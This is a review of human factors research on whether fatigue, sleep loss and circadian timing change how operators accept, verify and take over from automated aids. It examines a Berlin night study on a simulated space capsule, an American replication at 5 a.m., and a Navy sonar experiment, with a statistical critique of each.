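# Fatigue, Sleep Loss and Shift Length as Influences on Reliance on Automation

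## What fatigue is, and what it means to rely on an aid

Pilots, drivers, doctors and plant operators do much of their work with automated aids. An autopilot holds altitude, an alarm includes a diagnosis, and a program marks suspicious spots on a scan. Many of the same people work at night, for long stretches, or on too little sleep. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has a large literature on automation and another on fatigue, but few experiments on the two together. It is still unclear whether tired people rely more on automated aids, check them less, or do neither.

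Fatigue could plausibly make an operator rely on an aid more or less. A tired operator wants to do less, so she may hand over the work and stop checking the aid. But an operator who knows she is tired may also take more care, like a driver who slows down late at night and switches off the radio. In the best-known direct experiment, which ran through the night in Berlin, sleepy operators checked their aid more.

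Uyhelji, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Development of Biomarkers for Neurobehavioral Performance Impairment During Sleep Loss*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cite a twelve-year count of major American transport accident investigations. Fatigue was a finding or a contributing factor in about 20% of the investigations and in 23% of the aviation cases. The count covers fatigue in general, whether or not automation was involved.

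### Where fatigue comes from

"Fatigue" refers loosely to several conditions that build up and fade at different rates. A night worker often has most of them at once, which makes field studies hard to interpret.

The most familiar cause of fatigue is time awake, the number of hours since waking. The pressure to sleep rises through the waking day and falls during sleep. Fatigue from accumulated short sleep builds more slowly. Someone who sleeps five hours a night for two weeks is never awake for unusually long, but starts each day shorter of sleep than the day before. *Managing neurobehavioral capability when social expediency trumps biological imperatives* (Spaeth, Goel and Dinges, 2012) compares this longer-term balance to a reservoir, whose level helps determine how fast the pressure to sleep builds during the day. In one experiment it reviews, fourteen nights of four or six hours in bed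 produced cognitive deficits comparable to those from 24 to 48 hours without sleep. Researchers therefore distinguish sleep deprivation, going entirely without sleep for a period, from sleep restriction, sleeping too little over one or more nights.

Alertness also depends on the body clock. It rises and falls over roughly 24 hours and reaches a trough, the circadian low, in the early morning. A person who has been awake for twelve hours is therefore less alert at 4 a.m. than at 4 p.m. The trough can extend into the working day. Spaeth and colleagues report that the deficits of sleep-restricted people were largest at 8 a.m. and smallest in the late afternoon and early evening. An experiment that keeps people up all night and tests them around dawn changes both time awake and body-clock time, so it cannot separate their effects.

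Time on task, or how long a person has been doing the current job, can impair performance even in someone who slept well. People watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as a long watch goes on, a pattern known as the vigilance decrement. Monotonous work that leaves little to do, such as supervising drones that mostly fly themselves, causes passive fatigue, in which the person disengages without the exhaustion that comes from heavy demands. Sleep loss makes the effect of time on task worse.

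Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows waking. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, it levelled off about 35 minutes after people woke, though earlier work suggests that full recovery may take an hour. It matters most for people who must act as soon as they wake, such as doctors on call. In *Trait Interindividual Differences in the Magnitude of Subjective Sleepiness from Sleep Inertia*, Lundholm, Honn and colleagues (2021) brought 20 healthy adults into the laboratory three times and found that some people consistently wake up sleepier than others.

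### How researchers measure it

The standard performance test of fatigue is the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, or PVT. For usually ten minutes, the participant presses a button as fast as possible whenever a signal appears, at unpredictable intervals. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. Sleep researchers like the test because practice and talent hardly affect the score. The PVT measures sustained attention, which sleep loss impairs far more reliably than it impairs complex reasoning. A bad score is good evidence that someone is impaired, but it doesn't show how that person will respond to an aid's advice.

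Sleepiness scales record how sleepy people feel. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale runs from 1 to 9 and the Stanford Sleepiness Scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning sleepier. They take seconds to complete, so a researcher can repeat them throughout a shift. Their weakness is that people seem to get used to being short of sleep. In the fourteen-night experiment, lapses in attention rose almost linearly while sleepiness ratings levelled off. By the end, when their attention was worst, participants on four or six hours a night rated themselves as only slightly sleepy.

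Outside the laboratory, researchers often use actigraphy, in which a wrist-worn sensor records movement and software infers sleep from stillness. This is more accurate than asking people how long they slept. Spaeth and colleagues found that people reported about 0.8 hours more sleep than the sensor did, while in one comparison the sensor overstated sleep by about 18 minutes against a full laboratory recording. The sleep times can be entered into an alertness model. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (Borghetti, Curley and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual structure, in which one component follows the body clock, another falls during waking and recovers during sleep, and the two together give an estimate of alertness at any hour. The estimate describes a typical person with that sleep history and does not involve testing the particular pilot or nurse at that moment.

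### Who is affected, and whether they know it

People differ so much in how sleep loss affects them that it is hard to describe a typical person. Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, summarise earlier work as showing that about a third of healthy adults suffer badly from sleep loss, a third moderately, and a third little or not at all. They kept 23 adults awake for 36 hours on two occasions, between a month and almost six years apart. Lapses and errors on the ten-minute PVT, averaged over both occasions, ranged from fewer than one for the most resistant person to 23 for the most vulnerable.

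People who did badly the first time did badly again. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement between the two occasions, PVT lapses scored 0.82. Part of that stability could come from people who are slow even when rested. After Dennis and colleagues subtracted each person's rested score, the index stayed high for lapses (0.77) but dropped to 0.30 for response speed. So a stable vulnerability seems to exist, though how stable depends on the measure. A study of reliance with a dozen participants could easily draw mostly resistant people and find no effect.

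How sleepy people felt was only loosely related to how impaired they were. In the same 23 people, Karolinska sleepiness ratings did not correlate significantly with lapses, although a sample that small could miss a modest link. *Effects of circadian misalignment on cognition in chronic shift workers* did find a link, in that workers whose sleepiness rose most when they worked against their body clock also had the largest declines in sustained attention. However, the workers' ratings of their own performance did not track their results on any of the cognitive tests.

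The largest of these studies suggests that tired and rested people both judge their own performance poorly. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, randomly assigned 182 people to a night awake or to normal sleep, gave them five short cognitive tests the next day, and asked after each one how well they had done. The sleep-deprived group rated themselves lower, and as a group they had in fact done worse. They correctly placed themselves above or below the median performer 55% of the time, compared with 59% for the rested group and the 50% expected from guessing.

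If people decide whether to rely on an aid based on how tired they feel, but their ability to catch its mistakes depends on how impaired they actually are, then the people who hand work over to the aid may not be the ones who need it.

### Accepting, checking and taking over

Reliance means letting an automated aid do or decide something. The term covers both accepting the aid's output and leaving the aid unwatched, and a person can do one without the other.

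Suppose an alarm goes off in a water-treatment plant and the screen displays a diagnosis that pump 2 has failed. The operator can accept the diagnosis and order the repair, but she can first verify it by comparing it with independent information, here the pressure and flow readings. If the diagnosis is wrong or the system shuts down, she may have to run the pumps by hand. When tired, she might order the same repairs as always but stop checking the readings, and nobody would notice until the first wrong diagnosis. Or she might still check every reading but make mistakes with the manual controls. A study that recorded only her repair orders would miss both changes.

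Acceptance is the easiest of these to count. The agreement rate, which some papers call dependence, is the share of trials on which a person confirms the aid's recommendation, right or wrong. This measure is crude because careful checking and blind deference both produce high agreement when the aid is good. Splitting the trials by whether the aid was right separates misuse, which is accepting its wrong output, from disuse, which is rejecting or ignoring its right output. Researchers study verification by counting the readings a person opens before acting, timing the delay, or tracking the person's eyes. They can study takeover only when the aid fails, by measuring how fast and how well the person responds.

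*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) measured how far people accept advice from another person when they cannot verify it. In the experiment, 96 students estimated flight distances between European cities, saw an adviser's estimate, and then revised their own. Someone who guesses 400 km, sees 500 and settles on 450 has given the advice a weight of 50%. The average weight was 43% after a night awake and 34% after normal sleep. Most of the difference came from a mediocre adviser, whom participants knew to have ranked 52nd out of 100. Sleep-deprived participants gave this adviser's estimates a weight of 34%, while rested participants gave them 22%. For an adviser ranked 7th, the difference was small enough to be chance.

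The mediocre adviser's estimates were off by 55% on average, slightly worse than the sleep-deprived students' own first guesses, which were off by 52%, so the students' deference looks indiscriminate. However, they had nothing to check the advice against, and the adviser was supposedly a person. The experiment supports the idea that tired people accept more advice, but it doesn't show whether they would have checked it if they could.

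Complacency is a failure of verification in which someone monitors an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Watching a very reliable system less closely can be sensible, so complacency has to be judged against that rate. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, stress that complacency may appear only when manual work competes for attention. The classic evidence comes from a simulated flight task, described in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). People detected over 70% of engine faults when they did the monitoring themselves. When automation took over the monitoring and they had to steer and manage fuel by hand, they caught far fewer of its failures. The drop disappeared when watching the automation was their only task. A fatigue experiment that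 gives participants only one task may therefore find no complacency, whether they are tired or rested.

Automation bias means using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it also occurs with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it. If tired people take more shortcuts, fatigue could increase automation bias.

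The errors come in two forms. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's advice when it is wrong, as when an operator replaces pump 2 but the fault is a stuck valve. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when pressure falls, no alarm sounds, and the operator does not look. Fatigue may not affect both equally. Even a wrong alarm brings a drowsy operator back to the screen, but catching a silent failure takes unprompted attention, which sleep loss damages most.

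Taking over is harder still. Gouraud and colleagues describe operators who have drifted "out of the loop" as slower to notice a failure, decide whether to intervene, and find the right action. Sleep loss may slow them further, because a takeover is an abrupt switch from watching to doing. Spaeth and colleagues cite a study of new parents in which those short of sleep were slower at switching between tasks.

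### What the theories predict

According to the effort-conservation view, fatigue reduces people's motivation to exert effort, so they drop tasks that demand the most effort and seem to bring the least benefit. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* traces this idea back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. On this view, tired people may stop checking a reliable aid because nearly every check confirms what the screen already displayed.

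The supporting evidence is indirect. In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, sleep-deprived people judged an unattractive refrigerator more harshly than rested people did, apparently because they inferred its quality from its looks. By contrast, *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* found that sleep-deprived people did not use less information overall, but relied more on cues that an option was good enough and less on cues that it was the best. If that carried over to automated aids, a tired operator might check as many readings as before but accept weaker confirmation.

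Compensatory control, a theory from the psychologist Robert Hockey, allows for the opposite result. In Borghetti and colleagues' account, well-learned skills normally run in a lower loop that takes little effort. An "effort monitor" compares performance with the person's goals. When performance falls short, control can pass to an upper loop, where the person chooses either to put in more effort and accept the strain or to lower the goal and accept worse performance. People who care about the main task tend to protect it, and the effects appear elsewhere. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes these hidden effects, for example in side tasks or in mood, as "latent decrements".

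There is some evidence for the extra effort. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, participants reported trying harder on an attention test after short nights but still did worse. Hockey and Earle (2006), in *Control over the scheduling of simulated office work*, found that a heavy workload harmed performance on most secondary tasks less when people could schedule the work themselves. Compensation may therefore depend on some freedom to rearrange the job, which an operator tied to a fixed procedure lacks.

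Resource theories of vigilance treat declining performance as less a matter of choice. They hold that sustained attention draws on a limited stock that people cannot replenish during the watch, so detection falls even when they are trying. (Ego depletion, the theory behind much of the dispute over decision fatigue, applies a similar idea to self-control.) Critics object that nobody has specified what the resource is. Borghetti and colleagues prefer to explain the decline by motivation and "microlapses", gaps in attention lasting milliseconds that accumulate over time. In one simple reaction task, slow responses rose from 1% early on to over 5% by the end.

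Writers disagree about whether Hockey's theory is a resource theory. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* treats compensatory effort as a limited resource, while Borghetti and colleagues treat it as self-regulation. If effort is limited, a tired operator might check the aid more for an hour or two and then much less.

None of these theories began as a theory of automated aids, so their predictions for reliance take some working out:

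| Theory | Accepting the aid's output | Verifying it | Taking over when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort conservation | More acceptance, right or wrong, and so more commission errors | Fewer checks, with the laborious ones going first | Slower, because the operator has not kept up with the system |
| Compensatory control, if checking is part of the main task | No more commission errors than when rested, perhaps fewer | As many checks or more, while side tasks slip | Close to normal at first, at a price in strain |
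| Compensatory control, if checking is a side task | More commission errors | Fewer checks | Depends on whether the operator sees manual control as the main job |
| Resource theory | Little change early in a watch; more omission errors later | Worse monitoring as time on task grows, even with high motivation | Worse the later the failure comes |

The two rows for compensatory control show a weakness in the theory. It allows for more checking or less, depending on what the person is trying to protect, so it can explain almost any result after the fact. Lowering the goal also looks much like effort conservation. An experiment can test the theory by setting participants' priorities in advance, for instance by warning them that the aid sometimes errs and that they are responsible for a correct diagnosis. Performance on side tasks then provides much of the evidence. If tired people check more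 and either do worse on their side tasks or report greater strain, compensation is a good explanation. If they check less and report that the work was easier, they are saving effort.

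## The Berlin night experiment: sleepy operators who checked more

The Berlin experiment grew out of work at the University of Hull, where Robert Hockey's group kept people awake for a night and then put them in charge of a simulated life-support system. Hockey, Wastell and Sauer published one such study in 1998. Sauer (1997), in *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment.

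Sixteen people, most of them postgraduates in science or engineering, each worked four two-hour sessions, two after normal sleep and two after a supervised night awake. They were responsible for keeping the oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide in a space cabin within safe limits. Automatic controllers did this until something broke, and then the operator had to diagnose the fault and control the system by hand. In half the sessions, operators could look up any reading at any time. In the other half, the interface let them do so only after a warning appeared.

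After a night awake, participants controlled the cabin about as well as they did after normal sleep. Conditions were outside the limits 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% after sleep, a difference well within chance. But participants looked up the cabin readings less often and rated the work as more effort, at about 51 on a 100-point scale instead of 41. They also intervened slightly more, and the whole increase came from simple on/off commands, which take less planning than changing a setting. Sauer suspected that tired operators took the riskier approach of waiting for an alarm instead of checking for problems themselves.

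Sauer, Wastell, Hockey and Earle followed this in 2003 with a study of simulated occasional night work. The Berlin researchers interpreted the two studies together as showing that sleepy operators maintain their performance on their main task, handling faults, but do so by working harder, gathering information in less demanding ways and doing worse on secondary tasks.

Operators who wait for an alarm are relying on automation, and they might also accept a diagnosis from the screen without checking it. Sauer's experiment couldn't test this because his participants had no diagnostic aid. Three psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published an experiment in 2011 that did. In their introduction, they allowed for either outcome, since operators worried about their own tiredness might check more. In their discussion, they wrote that they had expected less checking and called the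 result surprising.

### The simulated capsule

AutoCAMS, the simulation used in Berlin, is based on the one used at Hull. It represents the life-support system of a remote space capsule, with five subsystems that normally run automatically and control oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve, a master alarm turns on and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which either the operator or the automation has to keep the affected subsystem in range. The alarm turns green after a correct repair but stays red after a wrong one, in which case the operator continues to control the subsystem by hand until the correct repair is complete.

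The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs that reveal the cause of a fault stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each click shows one for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore see which readings a person opened before ordering a repair and compare them with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. In most studies of automation, checking is much harder to measure.

As side tasks, participants logged the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked a "communication link" icon as fast as possible whenever it appeared, about twice a minute.

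The 32 participants were engineering students who earned €150 each. The researchers excluded extreme evening types, for whom 4 a.m. might not feel especially late. Everyone trained for four hours and then had to pass a 45-minute test. Half of them later worked with an aid that only displayed a diagnosis, so they had to issue the repair order and control the subsystem manually. The other half had an aid that displayed the same diagnosis and, once they confirmed it, carried out the whole repair and controlled the subsystem in the meantime.

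Each student worked a day session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and a night session from 4 to 8 a.m., a week apart, with the order balanced across students. They had to get up at 8 a.m. on both days, which the researchers checked with a movement sensor. By the start of the night session, they had been awake for 20 hours and were near the low point of the body clock. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. The students worked without the aid in the first and last blocks and with it in the middle three.

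The aid's diagnoses were correct for all 18 faults it covered in the first session and for the 18 regular faults in the second. At the end of the fourth block of the second session, the aid misdiagnosed a seventh fault. Half the participants experienced this failure at night and half during the day. The researchers had told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

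### More readings opened, fewer errors

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness (Stanford scale, 1 to 7) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Mean reaction time on the PVT | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Necessary readings opened before that order | 92% | 97% |
| Participants who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

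With the aid running, participants took about three seconds longer at night before ordering a repair, and they opened more of the readings they needed. Neither difference depended on which aid they had. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, almost half of the daytime group accepted it and ordered the wrong repair, compared with only one person at night.

The three extra seconds are weaker evidence of care than they seem, because someone who was just reading slowly would also have taken longer. The researchers also measured fault identification time, from the alarm to the correct repair order, as a measure of performance. With the aid, participants got more than 98% of faults right at the first attempt, so the two measures cover nearly the same seconds. A longer delay therefore counted as worse performance in one analysis and better verification in the other.

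The count of readings doesn't have this problem, because slowness alone would not make anyone open more of them. But the effect is small. Participants opened 92% of the necessary readings by day and 97% at night, which is one extra reading for every twenty they needed. The daytime figure left little room for improvement, and the difference only just reached statistical significance.

The result is more convincing because, within the daytime group, the people who made the error had also checked less. Across the aided blocks, the seven who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about 76% of the necessary readings on average, and they checked less over time. The nine who caught it had opened 95% and kept that up. On the critical fault, the seven opened 61.5% of the necessary readings and the nine opened all of them.

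Operators can open a reading without taking it in. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by the same three researchers on the same simulation, but without a night session. Of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to expose it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas people who caught the error slowed down sharply. The researchers compared this to looking without seeing.

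Sleepy people should be especially prone to looking at information without taking it in. If the night workers in the earlier experiment had only been clicking through the readings out of habit, many of them should have missed the contradiction, but only 1 of 16 did. In the 2012 experiment, 13 of 14 rested people with no aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, so having a wrong answer on the screen seems to have done very little harm at night.

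### What the extra care cost

The night workers checked more, but they also rated their effort higher than by day, and the rating jumped after the block in which the aid failed. They responded more slowly to the communication icon while dealing with faults. By day, the aid freed up some attention, and responses to the icon took 1.9 seconds instead of 2.0 without it. At night, responses slowed as the session went on, even while the aid was running. Performance on the other side task, logging carbon dioxide, did not measurably decline.

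This is close to what compensatory control theory predicts when people treat checking as part of their main task, but other explanations also fit. The researchers cited two studies in which people took fewer risks after going without sleep, so the night workers may just have been more cautious. They also suggested that participants checked to keep themselves awake, which is plausible because there was little to do. With the aid, a fault took less than a minute and a half from alarm to completed repair, so six faults left participants with only the side tasks for about half an hour of each 40-minute block. If people were checking to stay awake, the extra checking might disappear in a busy control room.

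The more automated aid helped tired participants more while it was running. Participants using it identified faults as quickly at night as by day. Those using the diagnosis-only aid were slower at night in the first aided block but caught up later.

The pattern reversed in the last block, when both groups had to work without an aid again. People who had used the more automated aid were slower to identify faults at night than by day and had more trouble keeping oxygen in range. People who had used the diagnosis-only aid handled the return to manual work about as well at night as by day. Time awake can't explain the difference between the groups, since both reached the last block at the same hour after the same night.

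One likely reason is that the diagnosis-only group had kept practising. For two hours, they had stabilised the capsule by hand during each repair, while the others had pressed a button to confirm. Manzey and colleagues found a hint of the same loss of skill in people who had not lost sleep. Participants with the less automated aids controlled the oxygen better by hand at the end of the session than at the beginning, while those with the most automated aid got slightly worse. In these rested participants, the loss affected manual control but not diagnosis, whereas after a night awake diagnosis slowed as well.

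The statistical evidence for the night-time impairment is weak. The pattern depends on a three-way interaction between time of day, block and type of aid, which reached p = 0.05 for identification time and only p < 0.09 for oxygen control. The researchers said they would report effects in this range because of their practical importance. Designing a control room around the finding would be unwise without a replication. But it suggests that people can check an aid's output carefully all night and still be poorly prepared to take over its job.

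### Would the result survive one more error?

The most quoted finding, one error at night against seven by day, comes from 32 people who each made a single decision. The researchers compared the groups with an analysis of variance, which suits measurements better than yes-or-no outcomes, and got p < 0.02. Fisher's exact test is a better choice for counts this small. In its two-sided form, it gives a probability of about 0.037 that chance alone would divide eight errors between two groups of sixteen at least this unevenly. That probability would have been about 0.11 if one more person had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, or about 0.08 with one fewer error by day.

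In the 2012 experiment, 18 of the 42 participants who had an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, almost the same rate as in the earlier daytime group (44%), so the daytime group does not seem to have been unusually careless. Adding those 42 people to it gives 25 errors among 58, and an exact test against the night group then gives a p-value of about 0.007. Even with a second error at night, the p-value would be about 0.04.

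That calculation is probably too generous, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two experiments and error rates on this simulation vary a lot. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier Berlin studies on essentially the same task in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked it more. If the true rate for these students were 21% both day and night, at most one person in a group of sixteen would make the error about 12% of the time.

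The order of the sessions is another complication. The aid always failed in the second session, so everyone who met the failure at night had first used the aid by day, and vice versa. A student who struggled through the night checking 18 diagnoses, all of them correct, might reasonably conclude when she came back rested a week later that checking was a waste of time. If she then missed the failure, her error would be due to what happened the week before, and only indirectly to how alert she was on the day.

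The 2012 experiment counts against this explanation, since its participants had no earlier night session and followed the wrong diagnosis just as often. An advantage for the night group is harder to rule out, because it had as much practice as the other group but got it while wide awake. The evidence on whether this matters is limited. In *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance*, novices who docked a simulated spacecraft did better in their second session than in their first, and they seemed to learn even when sleep-deprived. If that holds for AutoCAMS too, practising by day gave the night group little advantage. A cleaner design would have had the aid fail in the first session for half the participants.

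The order problem applies mainly to the errors. The experiment measured everyone's checking both by day and at night, so it compares the readings each person opened at night with those the same person opened by day.

### How sleepy, and how forewarned

The night workers felt sleepy, but they were not very impaired on the PVT, the standard measure. Their mean reaction time was 16 milliseconds, or about 5%, slower than by day. Even the slowest tenth of their responses averaged 446 milliseconds, below the 500-millisecond threshold for a lapse.

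They took this test at around 4 a.m., before the first block. The wrong diagnosis came more than two and a half hours later, and their sleepiness ratings rose during the session, so the PVT figures probably understate how tired they were by then. But one night without sleep in a paid experiment is very different from a third consecutive night shift. The result shows what people do when they are tired but still able to compensate, and doesn't establish how much fatigue they can compensate for.

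The warning to check matters at least as much. The researchers told participants that the aid could be wrong and that they should verify its diagnoses, so even a tired participant knew that doing the job properly included checking. Many real users get no such instruction, or got it once in training years ago. They may treat checking as optional, and it could be among the first things they drop when tired. The warning alone does not explain the night result, because the daytime group heard it too and almost half of them still followed the wrong diagnosis. But it may have had more effect on people who already doubted themselves.

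Finally, an alarm went off at every fault, so nobody could commit an omission error. This may be why the Berlin result differs so much from the Hull result. Sauer's tired operators looked less often at a system that seemed to be running normally, whereas the Berlin measures of verification cover only the seconds after an alarm. A person could neglect the readings between faults and still study them closely after an alarm.

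### The same simulation at 5 a.m.

An American experiment allows a partial test of that idea. In 2015 Clegg, Wickens and colleagues reported in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* on 49 people who worked with AutoCAMS at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. They wanted to isolate the effect of the body clock, so they did not keep anyone awake. Participants presumably came to the morning session from bed. Many probably lost some sleep, and some may still have been groggy, but they had not been up for 20 hours.

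The participants first completed two short blocks in which the aid was right. In the third block it gave a wrong diagnosis and wrong instructions, and in the fourth it was unavailable. As in Berlin, a master alarm went off at every fault, and the researchers told participants during training that the aid could fail and that they should verify its diagnoses.

Clegg and colleagues counted how often people looked up the oxygen and nitrogen levels before each fault, when no alarm was prompting them. The 5 a.m. group looked more often, most clearly just before the aid's first failure, but the difference disappeared afterwards. At Hull, by contrast, people who had been awake all night monitored less. So the distinction between monitoring before an alarm and checking after one can't by itself reconcile the earlier studies, though the length of time awake might. The Hull participants had lost a whole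 night's sleep and worked for two hours at a stretch, while the American blocks whose length was reported lasted 15 minutes or less.

Checking after the alarm changed less, and overall the two groups took about the same number of diagnostic steps before ordering a repair. The 5 a.m. group, but not the 5 p.m. group, took more steps when the aid's diagnosis was wrong than when it was right. That looks like the Berlin result on a smaller scale, but the interaction between time of day and type of failure was not significant (p = 0.08).

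More monitoring did not lead to better diagnosis. Participants' repair orders were correct 89% of the time when the aid was right and 17% of the time when it was wrong, with no reliable difference between morning and evening. They had 30 to 40 minutes of training, compared with four hours and a test in Berlin, so many may not have known the system well enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis even with the right readings open.

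The experiment therefore replicated the extra attention but not the drop in commission errors. It also put less strain on the operators, who were at the low point of the body clock but had not lost much sleep. Clegg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by members of the same group in which sleep deprivation did about three times as much damage during the body's night as during its day. They concluded that the strain in their own experiment had been weaker than they intended.

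Forty-seven participants also worked on a second simulation, at the opposite time of day from their AutoCAMS session. It resembles a cockpit, and participants had to keep a target centred, manage fuel pumps, answer radio calls, and watch a panel of lights and gauges, all at once. Time of day made no significant difference to the first three tasks. But when a red light came on in the panel, participants noticed it 85% of the time at 5 p.m. and only 64% of the time at 5 a.m.

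The sleepy operators missed more red lights on the panel only when the tracking task was at its hardest. People in earlier research had rated watching the panel as boring and as the least important of the four tasks. This was one significant result among many comparisons, and the other signals on the panel showed no such drop, so it may be partly due to chance, though it does fit a broader pattern. *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures*, a review of research on sleep in space, describes volunteers who went 72 hours without sleep in isolation. Their performance on highly complex simulated emergencies stayed fairly stable, while their performance on simpler operations suffered. But sleep loss combined with isolation also made people fail more often at a difficult manual docking task.

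The red light had no alarm, and nobody had told participants to prioritize it. In that respect, it was closer to a silent automation failure than anything was in the Berlin experiment, where the participants who checked carefully always knew when they had something to check.

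## Navy sonar operators kept awake for 24 hours

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the US Naval Health Research Center in which active-duty military personnel were kept awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects. They had formal training in the job the experiment simulated, whereas the volunteers at Hull and in Berlin were students who had only recently learned the task.

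In real missions, unmanned vehicles collect the images and operators scroll through them afterwards. Dangerous objects are so rare that an entire survey may contain none. Operators have to launch and monitor the vehicles on the water before they start on the images, and many are therefore tired when they begin.

### An aid that circles objects

Forty-one people took part, but the researchers analysed data from only 36 because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake. In each session, the operator searched a long strip of sonar data from practice missions, into which the researchers had inserted ten artificial targets. Five were of the type the operator had orders to find, and only these counted towards the hit rate. When the operator found a target, she drew a box around it, chose its type from a menu and rated her confidence from 1 to 5.

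The aid drew a dashed circle around anything that might be a target of the main type, and the operator clicked on the circle and pressed "Accept" or "Reject". The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its exact error rates are secret, but they resemble those of systems in service and stayed the same in every session. Operators knew which type of target the aid looked for, but had to work out for themselves how often it was wrong.

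The sessions began at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, and operators had up to three hours for each. About half of them worked without the aid in the first session, and the rest worked without it in the second. Everyone had it for the last two. Each operator therefore used the aid once while fairly alert, and the researchers treated that session as the baseline.

By the last session, the operators' average rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale had risen from about 4 to 8, the point at which staying alert takes some effort. An alertness model based on their wrist-sensor data scored them 58 out of 100, where anything below 70 counts as impaired.

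### Did tired operators accept more of its mistakes?

Smith and colleagues calculated misuse and disuse from the circles that each operator saw:

- Misuse = wrong circles accepted ÷ wrong circles seen
- Disuse = 100% − (correct circles accepted ÷ correct circles seen)

Suppose an aid circles 10 real targets and 20 rocks, and an operator accepts 8 of the targets and 5 of the rocks. Her misuse is 25%, because she accepted 5 of the 20 rocks, and her disuse is 20%, because she rejected 2 of the 10 targets. Neither figure can be worked out from her agreement rate, which is 13 out of 30, or 43%.

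If tired operators accepted more of what the aid circled, misuse would rise and disuse would fall. If they became worse at telling targets from rocks, both would rise.

| Measure, with the aid | Baseline | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% | 1.01 for a change |
| Disuse | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% | 9.7 for no change |
| Hit rate | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 10.9 for no change |
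| Time to finish | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min | 3,271 for a change |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 3.3 for a change |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 | 31 for a change |

Misuse and disuse both fell slightly after the baseline and then rose slightly between the two night sessions. Operators do not seem to have become more willing to accept whatever the aid circled. They found about four in five targets throughout, and they finished the last session half an hour faster than the baseline.

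The Bayes factors compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, in this case, that the average differed between sessions and that it did not. A factor of 9.7 for no change in disuse means the results were 9.7 times as probable if disuse stayed the same as if it changed. Someone who first thought both hypotheses equally likely should end up about 91% confident that disuse did not change.

For misuse, the factor was 1.01, which should leave that person at almost 50%. Smith and colleagues describe misuse as unchanged, but a factor this close to 1 is no evidence for either hypothesis. Since average misuse went down, a large increase seems unlikely. A small increase is still possible, as is a real decrease, which would fit the greater checking found at night in Berlin.

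A Bayes factor depends on how large a change the analysis allows for. Smith and colleagues got 9.7 using a standard setting meant for medium-sized effects, so their evidence against a small change in disuse is weaker than their evidence against a medium one.

### Practice, five targets and no unaided night

Operators were always sleepiest in the last sessions, when they had also had the most practice. If fatigue worsened their performance about as much as practice improved it, the results would show no change. Practice can even outweigh fatigue. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of fatigue in pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, reports that nine volunteers who stayed awake for 28 hours got better at a NASA robotics simulator.

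The first two Navy sessions give a rough idea of how much practice mattered, because operators felt about equally alert in both. Those who had the aid in the morning but not in the evening took 112 minutes in the first session and 73 in the second. Those who had it only in the evening took 105 minutes and then 94. Both groups sped up before anyone was short of sleep, so the faster work at night is not good evidence that tired operators were rushing. They may still have rushed, since they could go home to bed after finishing the last session.

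Misuse may have fallen with practice too. Operators who first used the aid in the morning accepted 31% of its wrong circles. Those who first used it in the evening, after one session of searching without it, accepted 23%, which is close to the figures for both night sessions. The two groups were different people, and the gap could easily be chance. But practice would explain the lower misuse at night more simply than extra caution would, and it could also be hiding some harm from fatigue.

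Each set of images had only five main targets, so one missed target lowered an operator's hit rate by 20 percentage points. The 36 operators together had 180 chances to find a main target in each session, and the two night sessions differed by about four hits. Disuse was measured just as coarsely, because the aid could circle at most five real targets per session. Disuse also varied widely between operators, with a standard deviation of around 20 to 25 percentage points.

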